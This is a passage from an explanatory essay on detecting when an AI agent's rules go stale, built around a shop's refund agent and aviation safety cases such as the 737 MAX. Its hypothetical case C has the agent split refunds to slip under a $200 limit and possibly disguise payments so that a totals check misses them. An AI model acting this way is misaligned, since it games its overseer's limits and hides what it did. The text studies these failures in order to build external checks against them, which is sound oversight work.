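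F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here η sets the time scale and β determines how quickly the failure rate rises. When β is 1, the rate is constant. The handbook recommends 4 for aluminium, which means that an uncracked structure becomes eight times as likely to crack on its next flight when its age doubles. The medical guidelines discussed earlier give a β of almost exactly 4. The match with aluminium is a coincidence, but if other written rules age similarly, a report about an old rule deserves more weight than the same report about a new one.

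### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of this system involved software called MCAS, which pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. A faulty sensor reading could trigger it repeatedly in normal flight.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring operators to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted nose-down movement. The software stayed the same, and the aircraft kept flying.

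In an analysis of 3 December, the FAA then predicted that the flaw, if not fixed, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The FAA had also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

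On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told a House committee that the agency had believed the November directive was sufficient, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019).

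Both accidents killed everyone aboard, so each of the 15 predicted crashes would count as roughly one weighted event. The estimate was therefore about 750 times the FAA's guideline at the time, which was 0.02. But that guideline helps the FAA decide whether to correct a design, and the FAA had already chosen to correct this one. It doesn't determine whether the aircraft may fly in the meantime. The National Academies point out that only the administrator can ground an aircraft type, and that engineers have no specific threshold for recommending a grounding.

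The estimate of 15 crashes could look less alarming over a few months, as a rough calculation shows. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service that winter, and the FAA could expect a fleet that size to have a crash about once in 24 years. The chance of a crash in the 14 weeks between the analysis and the Ethiopian accident was about 1%.

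The estimate was probably much too low, although the FAA may instead have been very unlucky. The formula only multiplies its factors, so an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. If the analysis had assumed that ten crews in a hundred would fail to react in time, instead of one, it would have predicted 150 crashes.

The draft handbook recommends checking an estimate by applying it to flights that have already taken place. At the predicted rate, the FAA should have expected less than a tenth of a crash between the MAX's entry into service in May 2017 and the end of October 2018, but there had been one. The check is biased because the FAA would not have been analysing MCAS without that crash, but the gap should at least have made the agency doubt its assumption about crews.

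The number of expected deaths allowed during the correction period also matters. On the same rough figures, the fleet would accumulate about seven expected deaths a year and take around five months to reach the usual limit of three. The FAA could therefore have regarded continued flights as acceptable even though a second crash was only four months away. Under the draft's stricter limit of one death, the agency would have had about seven weeks. HSToday reports that the inspector general later found, with some reservations, that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its overall process for assessing risk. If so, better compliance with that process would not have been enough.

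The grounding lasted until 18 November 2020. That day, the FAA issued a new directive for the aircraft already built and set minimum requirements for pilot training, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

### Criticisms of TARAM

Congress ordered an outside review of the method in 2020, after questions about the 737 MAX analysis. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the review two years later with 13 recommendations. The review committee considered the method's basic structure reasonable, including the causal chain from a failure to an accident. Most of its criticisms were about the numbers that go into the formula and how the FAA uses the results.

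The National Academies found that TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably crews perform in the circumstances they face. When engineers lacked data on conditional probabilities, they relied mainly on their own judgement. The committee recommended measuring how flight, cabin and maintenance crews perform in a wide range of conditions, as the nuclear and space industries already try to do.

TARAM also produced a single estimate, with no range around it. Engineers sometimes varied one input at a time to see how the result changed, but this was at their discretion. The National Academies argued that this practice could not replace a proper uncertainty analysis, which they recommended wherever practical. The draft handbook now recommends varying the inputs when uncertainty is high, but advises against setting them all to pessimistic values at once, because this can draw decision-makers towards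 unrealistic worst cases and away from the outcomes they should expect. That concern is fair, but an engineer who varies only one or two inputs may not discover how bad the combined effect of several errors could be.

The FAA's risk assessment method, TARAM, had itself become outdated, and the agency had no reliable way of noticing. The National Academies reported that the FAA had not updated the handbook in more than a decade, and that after a retirement only one recognised expert on TARAM remained. The risk guidelines relied on accident rates from 2002 to 2006. The FAA had planned a committee with the industry in 2015 but never set it up, and no agreement obliged manufacturers and airlines to supply the data that analysts needed.

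### The MD-11 accident

The FAA responded differently after a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville on 4 November 2025 and crashed. Four days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive prohibiting MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them and made any necessary repairs. On 14 November it extended the prohibition to the related DC-10 family.

The 2018 directive came nine days after the first crash and left the aircraft flying with new instructions for crews. The 2025 directive grounded the aircraft until each one was shown to be safe. In the terms used for agents, the two directives set different interim defaults. The fault itself may explain much of the difference, since no instructions could reliably save an aircraft whose engine has come off at take-off. Grounding a small number of old freighters also costs far less than grounding a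 new airliner. Still, the FAA acted on the MD-11 without knowing the exact cause of the accident or waiting for a second one.

Investigators later found fatigue cracks in the structure that attached the engine to the wing. They also reported that Boeing had written to operators in 2011 about four earlier failures of a bearing part in the same mount. Boeing had concluded that such failures would not endanger a flight. The earliest reports were available more than 14 years before the crash, but the people who assessed them underestimated the danger.

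### Near misses and requests for exceptions

Crews can report a problem before anyone is hurt. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2019) noted that crews had reported problems with the Lion Air aircraft on 26, 27 and 28 October 2018. On 28 October, the pilots had trouble similar to that of the fatal flight, but they switched to manual trim, flew without the autopilot and landed safely in Jakarta. They reported the problem to the airline, which serviced and tested the aircraft and declared it ready to fly, but it crashed the next day.

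The report reached people who could repair one aircraft, but it did not get in time to anyone who could correct the design. The same can easily happen in the shop. When a buyer writes that a lost parcel has arrived, a support worker thanks the buyer, arranges for the refund to be returned and closes the ticket. Each message gets a sensible answer, but the overseer never sees the messages together. If support staff marked every ticket on which a refunded parcel later arrived, the overseer could count these tickets by carrier and notice any increase.

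Near misses should be more common than accidents, which makes them a better source of warnings. If 99 crews in 100 could handle the MCAS failure, the FAA would have seen about 99 recoveries for each crash. But people often don't report an event that ended well, particularly if they might be punished for reporting it. The National Academies stress that voluntary reporting depends on trust and on protections for the people who supply the data.

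Requests for exceptions are another early sign. Under the eCFR rules, anyone may propose an "alternative method of compliance" with a directive, or a different compliance time, if the proposal provides an acceptable level of safety. The proposal normally goes to the operator's principal inspector, who may add comments, and then to the manager of the FAA office named in the directive. The operator can use the alternative only after that manager approves it. The office provides information about alternatives it has approved, so other operators with the same difficulty can learn of them.

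A single request may concern an unusual aircraft, but if many operators ask for the same alternative, the directive probably doesn't suit a whole class of aircraft. The FAA also uses requests to improve its internal rules. Under its order on monitoring safety, staff who cannot meet a requirement are to request a deviation before they invent a workaround. The order notes that deviations typically lead to improvements in later versions, and its 2023 revision incorporated several deviations that staff had obtained under the previous version.

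A request for an exception arrives before the requester acts, so it can pass the test for the case that prompted it. For example, a support worker might ask to refund a buyer whose lost parcel cost $205. Several such requests a week would suggest that the $200 limit is too low. But people ask for exceptions only when a rule blocks what they want to do, so these requests don't reveal rules that permit too much, as the refund rule does after the carrier's change.

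### How quickly reports could correct an agent's rule

Reports about AI agents are unusually informative because two shops that run the same model with the same instructions have nearly the same agent, whereas aircraft of the same type age differently. If one copy of an agent splits a refund, another will probably do so in similar circumstances. The circumstances still have to match, so a report that a carrier has changed the meaning of "lost" doesn't help a shop that uses a different carrier.

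In case A, how well reports work depends mainly on the share of buyers who send them. Suppose the agent issues 50 wrong refunds a day, and one buyer in 200 tells the shop that the parcel has arrived. If the overseer recognises the first report as a warning, they discover the error after 200 wrong refunds on average, or four days. The best schedule of fixed reviews allowed about 850 wrong refunds. But if only one buyer in 2,000 reports the error, discovering it takes an average of 2,000 wrong refunds, or 40 days, and fixed reviews do better. The two methods perform equally well when about one buyer in 850 reports the error.

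These figures are somewhat optimistic. A few lost parcels turn up even in normal times, so the first letter might mean nothing. An overseer who waited for a second letter would let through about 400 wrong refunds instead of 200.

Shops could do better by pooling their reports. Suppose the agent's supplier serves 100 shops that use the same rule and carrier, and each issues 50 wrong refunds a day. The first letter would reach one of the shops after about an hour, when the average shop had issued only two wrong refunds. If the supplier then took three days to confirm the problem and warn every shop, each would issue another 150. Faster detection would hardly help then, so the supplier should respond faster or have the agents stop issuing these refunds while it investigates.

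Governments have begun to require reports about AI, but for much graver events. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model or by tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These reports resemble near-miss reports because they do not require any injury.

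The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

A wrong refund falls well below these thresholds. The duties also apply to the companies that develop the models, but the shop wrote the rule that doesn't fit. An overseer who wants reports of stale rules has to set up a channel for them.

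In case B, the quality of the report depends on whether the agent refunds the buyer for the seized parcel. If it refuses, the buyer will probably complain within a day or two and explain that customs has the parcel. The overseer can then add a clause before the next seizure, and other shops can add one before their first seizure. But if the agent pays, the buyer has no reason to write, and the shop may never find out that its rule omits seizures.

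Case C is worse still, because nobody who knows about the split refund has a reason to report it. The buyer has received the full $380 and the agent has closed the ticket. A pilot who notices a fault, by contrast, has a strong reason to report it, since he may have to fly the aircraft again. Only the shop has a reason to report the split refund, and it doesn't know about it. An accountant might eventually compare refunds with order values and report the problem, but by then the agent could have been splitting refunds for months.

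## Checking the conditions a rule depends on

When approving a rule, the overseer can list the conditions that must stay true for it to make sense, so that nobody has to work them out long afterwards, as happens with reviews and reports. Each condition gets a measurement and a limit. A person or program checks the measurement on a schedule or before every action, and a failed check suspends the rule.

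The refund rule, for example, makes sense only if the carrier searches for a parcel before marking it lost. A full review of the rule costs the shop $2,000, but looking up one fact about a parcel costs almost nothing, so a program can do it before every refund.

### Signposts and triggers

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army's long-range planning. Planners start with an existing plan and list its assumptions, which are the assertions about the future that it depends on. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. For each assumption that is both, the planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in its vulnerability.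 They also look for ways to keep the assumption true and to prepare for its failure. The shop could do the first by writing a search into its contract with the carrier, and the second by drafting a replacement rule in advance.

A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues expect ambiguity to be harder to rule out than deception. Participants in one workshop imagined that the Army no longer played a primary role in keeping the world stable, perhaps because the United Nations had taken over. Despite much effort, they could not name a single event that would clearly show this had happened.

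Planners at the oil company Shell found a better signpost when the company was considering an expensive platform for a gas field. Shell had assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet gas. A political thaw might end that limit, so the planners listed people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev. His rise in 1985 gave them a warning while the limit was still in place. The story comes from a book on strategic planning, which is more likely to include signposts that worked than ones that misled people.

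Dynamic adaptive planning, which Walker (2014) describes in *Adapt or Perish*, adds a prepared response. Policymakers state the conditions necessary for success and choose signposts to monitor. They then set triggers, the critical levels at which they will act, and decide before the policy takes effect whether each one calls for defending the policy, correcting it or reassessing it altogether. The shop's signpost could be the share of "lost" parcels that later arrive. If that share reached a trigger of 5%, the agent would ask before each refund.

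### Indicators built from design assumptions

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, applies the idea to industrial safety. Engineers assume many things about how a system's parts, operators and surroundings will behave. Leveson proposes monitoring these assumptions to find any that were wrong from the start or have become wrong since. She uses signposts for changes engineers expect, such as new construction nearby, and more general checks for changes nobody planned.

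Engineers decide which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life. They do not estimate how likely failure is, because Leveson distrusts such estimates. Boeing had assumed that a battery problem on its 787 would occur once in ten million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. The shop can see that its carrier might change procedures, even though it can only guess how often.

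This standard can produce a very long list, however, because many things might happen. NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and Leveson reports that none of them helped predict the loss. She recommends tying every indicator to a specific assumption and leaving out any that are not needed to prevent accidents.

People may also tamper with an indicator that gets in their way. In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant's manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool. When staff turned the unit off, most likely to save money, they also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, so it could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found alarms and other safety devices out of order or inadequate,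 but the company did not make sure they were fixed.

Automatic suspension would help with ignored warnings, provided the agent cannot override it. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a protocol in which software outside the agent enforces the pause. The software halts a session when a measurement crosses a declared threshold, or when the mission the session serves is no longer active. The agent cannot change the records under the software's control until a designated person decides what to do or a time limit runs out. The protocol is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. The draft lists the pause as a security concern, because an attacker who could trip the threshold at will could stop the shop from paying anyone.

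### Planned adaptation in US regulation

Government agencies have tried to connect rules to evidence in this way, but few have kept it up. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that commit in advance to reconsidering a policy and gather new facts for that purpose. They judged that only five of the 32 reported initiatives they collected qualified.

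More than half of the 32 programmes failed because the researchers could not confirm that they had happened, or because they made no substantive change to a rule. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence about the rules' effects, while several gathered evidence but did not change the rules. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

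The five successes were in air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. McCray and colleagues call the drug programme a weak example, because it relied on busy doctors to suspect and report side effects. Both nutrition programmes had lost their regular funding and reviewed standards only when they could find sponsors.

The air quality programme is the most developed. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind each standard every five years. Agency researchers summarise the evidence, outside scientists check the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new standard. The agency has often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits. Still, the reviews changed what it measures. Its early standard limited the total amount of particles in the air, but studies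 linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the agency switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across. It later added a limit for those under 2.5. The shop's overseer should similarly expect to revise the indicators as well as the rule.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. The shop could do the same by having its accountants, rather than its support staff, count the refunded parcels that later arrive, since support staff like quick refunds and might not check carefully. McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders, notably Congress, had imposed planned adaptation on agencies that did not want it. Their survey shows that the approach is feasible, but it did not compare how quickly agencies with and without such programmes discovered stale rules.

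### Operational design domains

The maker of an automated vehicle lists the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain types of road, speeds and weather. Engineers call this list the vehicle's operational design domain. The conditions need to be checked continuously, because the vehicle should hand control to a person or come to a safe stop if it is about to leave the domain.

The shop's overseer could limit the refund rule in the same way. The rule might apply only to domestic parcels sent with one carrier and with a tracking status of "in transit", "delivered" or "lost". The agent would have to ask in all other cases. The overseer would then only have to describe the familiar cases, which is much easier than predicting everything that could go wrong.

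A domain check works only if the system can detect that it has left the domain. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, use driving examples to show how agents in general can fail to do this. A vehicle trained at ordinary speeds may have to drive far above 100 miles an hour. It can interpret the situation but has no reliable policy for it. A camera system that has never encountered snow receives images of a snowy road but has no concept of snow with which to interpret them. Near a volcano, a vehicle whose sensors cannot distinguish lava from rock will steer around both in the same way. Case A resembles the lava example, because the agent reads only the word "lost" and the carrier's new practice does not change that word.

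Wray and colleagues set out eight requirements for an agent facing situations its policies did not anticipate. It must survive the first encounter, because one failure may be catastrophic, and act where it cannot undo its mistakes. It must balance several long-term goals with only a partial view of its surroundings. It must also adapt its strategies, respond in the time available, keep pursuing its task, and improve after very few exposures.

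By these standards a fixed fallback is inadequate. A drone that flies back to base whenever something unfamiliar happens abandons its mission and learns nothing, and the fallback works only if the designers chose the right events to trigger it. Wray and colleagues propose that an agent should quickly judge how novel, urgent and controllable a situation is, then use that judgement to choose how to make its decision. It might take a fast, safe action if the situation is threatening, and think for longer if it is harmless. They have not built or tested such an agent.

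Some of these requirements suit a drone better than an agent that handles a shop's refunds. A refund can usually wait a few hours, so the agent loses little by stopping to ask, and the overseer doesn't want it to keep pursuing its task in situations its rule doesn't cover. The requirement to respond in time still applies, because the check has to finish before the payment goes out.

### A worked check for case A

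In January the overseer writes down the condition "the carrier marks a parcel lost only after a search". The condition is important because the shop would not refund buyers so readily without a search, and it is vulnerable because the carrier can change its procedure.

One possible indicator is the share of parcels refunded as lost in the past 14 days that the carrier has since delivered. The shop can calculate this from tracking numbers without waiting for buyers to write. Suppose the agent normally refunds 40 lost parcels a day and the indicator is normally 2%, or about 11 of 560 parcels. Chance alone will often move that count by three or four, so a trigger of 5%, or 28 parcels, would cause very few false alarms.

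On day 1 the carrier starts marking parcels as lost after 48 hours, and the agent starts issuing 50 wrong refunds a day. Suppose the parcels refunded on a given day arrive evenly over ten days, beginning on the fourth day after the refund. For simplicity, the table leaves out parcels the carrier was already searching for when it changed its practice.

| End of day | Wrong refunds so far | All refunds in the past 14 days | Parcels since delivered | Share |
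|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 810 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 300 | 860 | 26 | 3.0% |
| 7 | 350 | 910 | 41 | 4.5% |
| 8 | 400 | 960 | 61 | 6.4% |

The indicator crosses the trigger on day 8, after 400 wrong refunds, less than half of the 850 that the best schedule of fixed reviews would allow. A trigger of 3% would fire two days sooner, but also on about 6% of ordinary days. Because the indicator measures a consequence of the misfit, no trigger can respond to the change before day 5, when the first late parcels arrive. By then the agent has issued 200 wrong refunds.

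The number of refunds changes faster, jumping from 40 to 90 on the first day. A trigger set at 70 would fire that evening, after about 39 wrong refunds. But a snowstorm or a big sale could also produce 70 refunds, so the overseer would have to investigate the cause.

Checking the carrier's procedure directly can work even better. The agent reads only the word "lost", but the carrier's tracking history may also give the date of the last scan. Under the old procedure, the carrier waits at least ten days after that scan before marking a parcel lost, so a program can check the gap before every refund. The first parcel the carrier marks lost after 48 hours fails the check, and the program suspends the rule before the agent issues any wrong refunds.

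The warning can come even earlier if the carrier announces its plans. The shop could negotiate a month's notice of any change, or have a program compare the carrier's published terms with a saved copy every night. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018) describes a similar sequence for flooding in New Zealand, in which an early signal warns that a decision is approaching and a later trigger starts the change of plan before flooding reaches a harmful level. If the shop needs five days to approve a new rule, its trigger must come at least five days before the carrier's new procedure begins.

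Direct checks can also miss problems. The carrier might wait ten days without searching, or one of its depots might ignore the published procedure. The share of parcels later delivered would rise in both cases, so this slower indicator is worth keeping as a backup.

### Assumptions that nobody lists

The example makes the method look better than it is, because it starts with the condition that later fails. An overseer who had thought of the scan date in January could have put it in the rule. The main weakness of condition checks is that people do not list assumptions they are unaware of making. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners cannot know when they have found all their assumptions.

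They reply that a deliberate search finds many. They identified 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit, in documents describing a future Army doctrine and in discussions with the people who wrote it. They recommend looking for choices in a plan and asking what would make each one correct. The refund rule, for example, relies on the carrier's mark instead of, say, the number of days a parcel is late. That choice is correct only if the mark is reliable, which raises the question of how the carrier decides which parcels to mark.

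They also ran an exercise with 16 experts, 14 of whom finished it. The experts imagined that they had heard nothing about the world for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before judging whether the Army's doctrine still suited the world. The questions showed what the experts thought might change, and the team compared them with its list of assumptions. An overseer could do the same by imagining a return to the shop after a year away. Before switching the agent back on, the overseer might ask, "Does the carrier still search before it marks a parcel lost?"

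Outsiders can also help find unstated assumptions. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, suggests giving them a list presented as all the important assumptions the planners could think of, because people enjoy pointing out obvious omissions. He recalls a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning was surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar says a typical application uncovers at least one or two such assumptions. He admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented. The success stories also come from the method's own developers.

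Another reply is to monitor results as well as conditions. Walker's signposts include measures of whether a policy is achieving its goals, which can reveal a problem even if nobody listed its cause. If the shop tracks how much it loses on refunds, it will eventually notice any change that makes them more expensive. Prompt payment would be the wrong result to measure, as it would be in a scheduled review.

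### Unfamiliar statuses and repeated payments

In case B, the condition about searches gives no warning, because the carrier has not marked the seized parcel lost. An operational design domain can catch the problem even if the overseer has never thought about customs. Once the tracking status changes to "held by customs", the parcel falls outside the list of familiar cases and the agent has to ask before it acts. But if the carrier labels the parcel "in transit", the parcel passes the domain check and the agent treats it as merely late. Statistical measures of unfamiliarity could detect other differences, but only if the seizure leaves some trace in the data.

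In case C, the rule relies on the agent making only one refund for each lost parcel. A program can check this by adding up all refunds on the order before it releases a payment. It would allow the first $190 and stop the second, because the total would exceed $200. The check therefore passes the test, but only if the overseer thinks of it. An overseer listing possible changes in the outside world could easily forget to include the agent's own actions.

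Monitoring results would not make up for that omission if the shop tracks the number of closed tickets, because splitting refunds raises that number. The agent might also evade the check on totals by recording the second payment as a goodwill credit or attaching it to another order. The program should therefore use payment records that the agent cannot edit and count every payment to the same buyer, however the agent labels it.

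## Novelty detectors that escalate unfamiliar cases

A novelty detector is a program outside the agent that compares each new case with cases the overseer has already considered, and escalates the new case if it differs by more than a set threshold. It doesn't need a list of conditions, so it may catch a problem that nobody thought to write down. For example, the shop's overseer might review several hundred past tickets and confirm that the refund rule gave an acceptable result in each. If a new ticket resembles none of them, the detector holds the payment and refers the ticket to the overseer.

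Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends this kind of monitoring, particularly before irreversible actions such as financial transfers. It also warns that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

### Novel to whom

Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* that novelty depends on what an observer remembers and can infer, and is not a property of things in the world. Something is novel if the observer doesn't remember meeting it and could never have worked out that it could exist. For practical purposes, it is also novel if working that out would have taken too long. An overseer who has reviewed refunds of $50 and $100 has in effect covered one of $75, so it would not be novel to her. She could probably have thought of customs seizures too,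 but only with more time than she had, so for practical purposes they are novel to her.

The detector should compare new tickets with the ones the overseer reviewed, not with the training data of the language model inside the shop's agent. That training data almost certainly covers customs seizures, so comparing against it would make a seized parcel look familiar even though the case is new to the overseer. The detector also has less information than she does, because it has only the fields in the record.

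A series of cases can be novel even when each case is ordinary. Ninety refunds in a day would be unusual for the shop, though each one might look like the previous day's refunds. Detecting an unusual series takes a different method from detecting a single unusual ticket.

### Ranking a case among reviewed cases

The detector first gives each ticket a strangeness score. The score might be the ticket's distance from the most similar reviewed ticket, based on the parcel's value, destination and tracking status. These scores rank tickets, but *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that an operator can't determine from them how often a given threshold will flag normal cases by mistake.

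A conformal p-value answers that question by using the score's rank. The shop builds the score from one set of reviewed tickets and keeps another n as reference cases. If s(x) is the strangeness of a new ticket x, and s(Xᵢ) that of reference case i, then

p(x) = (1 + number of reference cases with s(Xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula with the scores reversed, so that stranger cases get lower scores. Suppose the shop has 400 reference cases and three of them are at least as strange as the new ticket. The ticket's p-value is 4/401, or about 0.01. If the ticket comes from the same source as the reference cases, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 401. A detector that escalates every ticket with a p-value of 0.05 or less will therefore escalate at most 5% of ordinary tickets on average,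 however crude the score. This guarantee covers only false alarms, and a detector with a crude score may still miss unfamiliar tickets because they get ordinary ranks.

"On average" here means across all the reference sets the shop might have drawn, as Bates and colleagues emphasise. The shop has only one set, so its own rate of false alarms may differ from the average. With 400 reference cases and a threshold of 0.05, that rate will usually lie between about 3% and 7%, or 15 to 36 false alarms a day. The paper also offers a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds for all but a small, preset fraction of reference sets, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

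Another option is to limit the share of flagged cases that are ordinary to an average of at most q. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts a batch of m p-values in ascending order, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the cases with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds for conformal p-values. The procedure would not help the shop much at first. With 500 tickets and q set at 20%, the k-th p-value has to be at most 0.0004k, but the smallest p-value possible with 400 reference cases is about 0.0025. The procedure would therefore flag either no tickets or at least seven, and would miss a single very strange ticket. The shop would also have to hold each day's refunds until the whole batch was in.

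### Estimating how many kinds nobody has seen

The overseer may also want to know, before relying on the rule, how much her 400 reference cases leave out. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 gives an estimate. It came out of his work with Alan Turing on code-breaking at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). If n is the number of cases and n₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is about

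n₁ / n

This is because a ticket's kind is missing from the other 399 only if the ticket is the only one of its kind. If 12 kinds appear once, that is true of 12 of the 400 tickets, or 3%. About 3% of new cases should therefore be of kinds the overseer has not reviewed, or about 15 a day if the agent makes 500 decisions a day.

The estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any mix of kinds, but for 400 cases the bound is 26 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence. A less cautious approximation puts the standard error at √(n₁ + 2n₂)/n, where n₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice. If n₂ is 6, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the true number is probably between 3 and 27 cases a day.

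The result depends heavily on how finely cases are divided into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the method to data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting one dataset by activity gave 14 kinds, but adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer distinctions, about 95% of the probability fell on kinds with fewer than five examples. The shop's 3% could similarly rise if it treated parcels to each country as a separate kind.

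Software that sorts the cases can also introduce errors. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the estimate. People who checked the automatic labels in *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, found that similar cases had received different labels.

Even with a good estimate, the overseer knows only how many unseen kinds of ticket to expect, not which tickets will belong to them. The estimate also depends on her having reviewed a random sample and on the mix of tickets staying the same. If a new tariff causes a wave of seizures in March, she cannot predict it from a January sample.

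### Detecting gradual drift

A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, can detect small changes in a stream of cases. It adds up weak evidence that would mean little on any one day. Let f₀(x) be the probability of observing x in normal operation, and f₁(x) its probability after the change the overseer is worried about. The chart starts at W₀ = 0 and updates after each observation:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)])

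The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. W keeps falling back to zero in normal operation because the logarithm is negative on average, but it climbs after the change, when the logarithm becomes positive on average.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of threshold with a simulated change too small to spot by eye, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With the threshold h set to 2, the chart detected the shift after 60 more observations. Lowering h to 1 would have sped up detection but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

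Suppose the carrier's new practice begins at only one depot and produces ten wrong refunds a day. Refunds rise from 40 to 50 in every 500 decisions, or from 8% to 10%. The trigger of 70 refunds a day, which would have caught the larger change on its first evening, would now fire on fewer than one day in 200. A CUSUM chart adds log(0.10/0.08), or 0.223, to W for each refund and subtracts 0.022 for each decision that isn't a refund. After the change, W rises by an average of 0.00253 per decision. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the distributions before and after the change are.

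The delay is about h divided by that figure. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) bounds false alarms at an average of no more than one per eʰ observations.

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm, at least | Delay after the change | Wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 98 days | 8.5 days | 85 |
| 12.2 | 398 days | 9.6 days | 96 |

The higher threshold makes false alarms four times rarer but adds about one day to the delay. The delays are approximate, and the upper bound in the same paper adds about a day and a half. Either threshold does much better than the cheapest schedule of fixed reviews, which would let through about 380 wrong refunds at this rate. No CUSUM chart of refunds can warn the shop before the first wrong refund, because the chart works by adding up evidence from wrong refunds.

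The formula for false alarms treats decisions as independent, but refunds are correlated, since one snowstorm can delay hundreds of parcels and requests in December differ from those in June. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about interactions with language models, where the next observation often depends on earlier ones. A fixed baseline may also work poorly if the agents themselves learn and change. Recalculating the baseline from recent data can help, but the baseline will then absorb any misfit that grows slowly enough, and the detector will miss it.

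A chart can also stay flat while the reasons behind the agent's decisions change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons over time. In the shop, refunds for late parcels could rise while refunds for genuinely lost ones fall, leaving the chart flat.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of the agent's 500 daily decisions are misfits, and a detector catches 80% of misfits while flagging 5% of everything else. It flags 4 of the 5 misfits and about 25 of the other 495 cases. The overseer gets about 29 alarms a day, of which 4, or 14%, are real. In general, if π is the share of cases that are misfits, the share of alarms that are real (the detector's precision) is

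precision = π × detection rate / [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

Precision is low mostly because π is small. If the overseer improves the rule until there is only one misfit a day, precision falls to 3% with the same detector. For half the alarms to be real at the original misfit rate, the shop would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to 0.8% without losing any detections.

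An overseer can handle 29 alarms far more easily than 500 prompts, provided they still read the twentieth as carefully as the first. A stale rule also produces the same misfit repeatedly, which gives the detector several chances to catch it. If each of five misfits had an independent 80% chance of detection, the detector would miss all five only about once in 3,000 days. But late parcels marked lost look alike, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the rest.

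### Measurements on language-model agents

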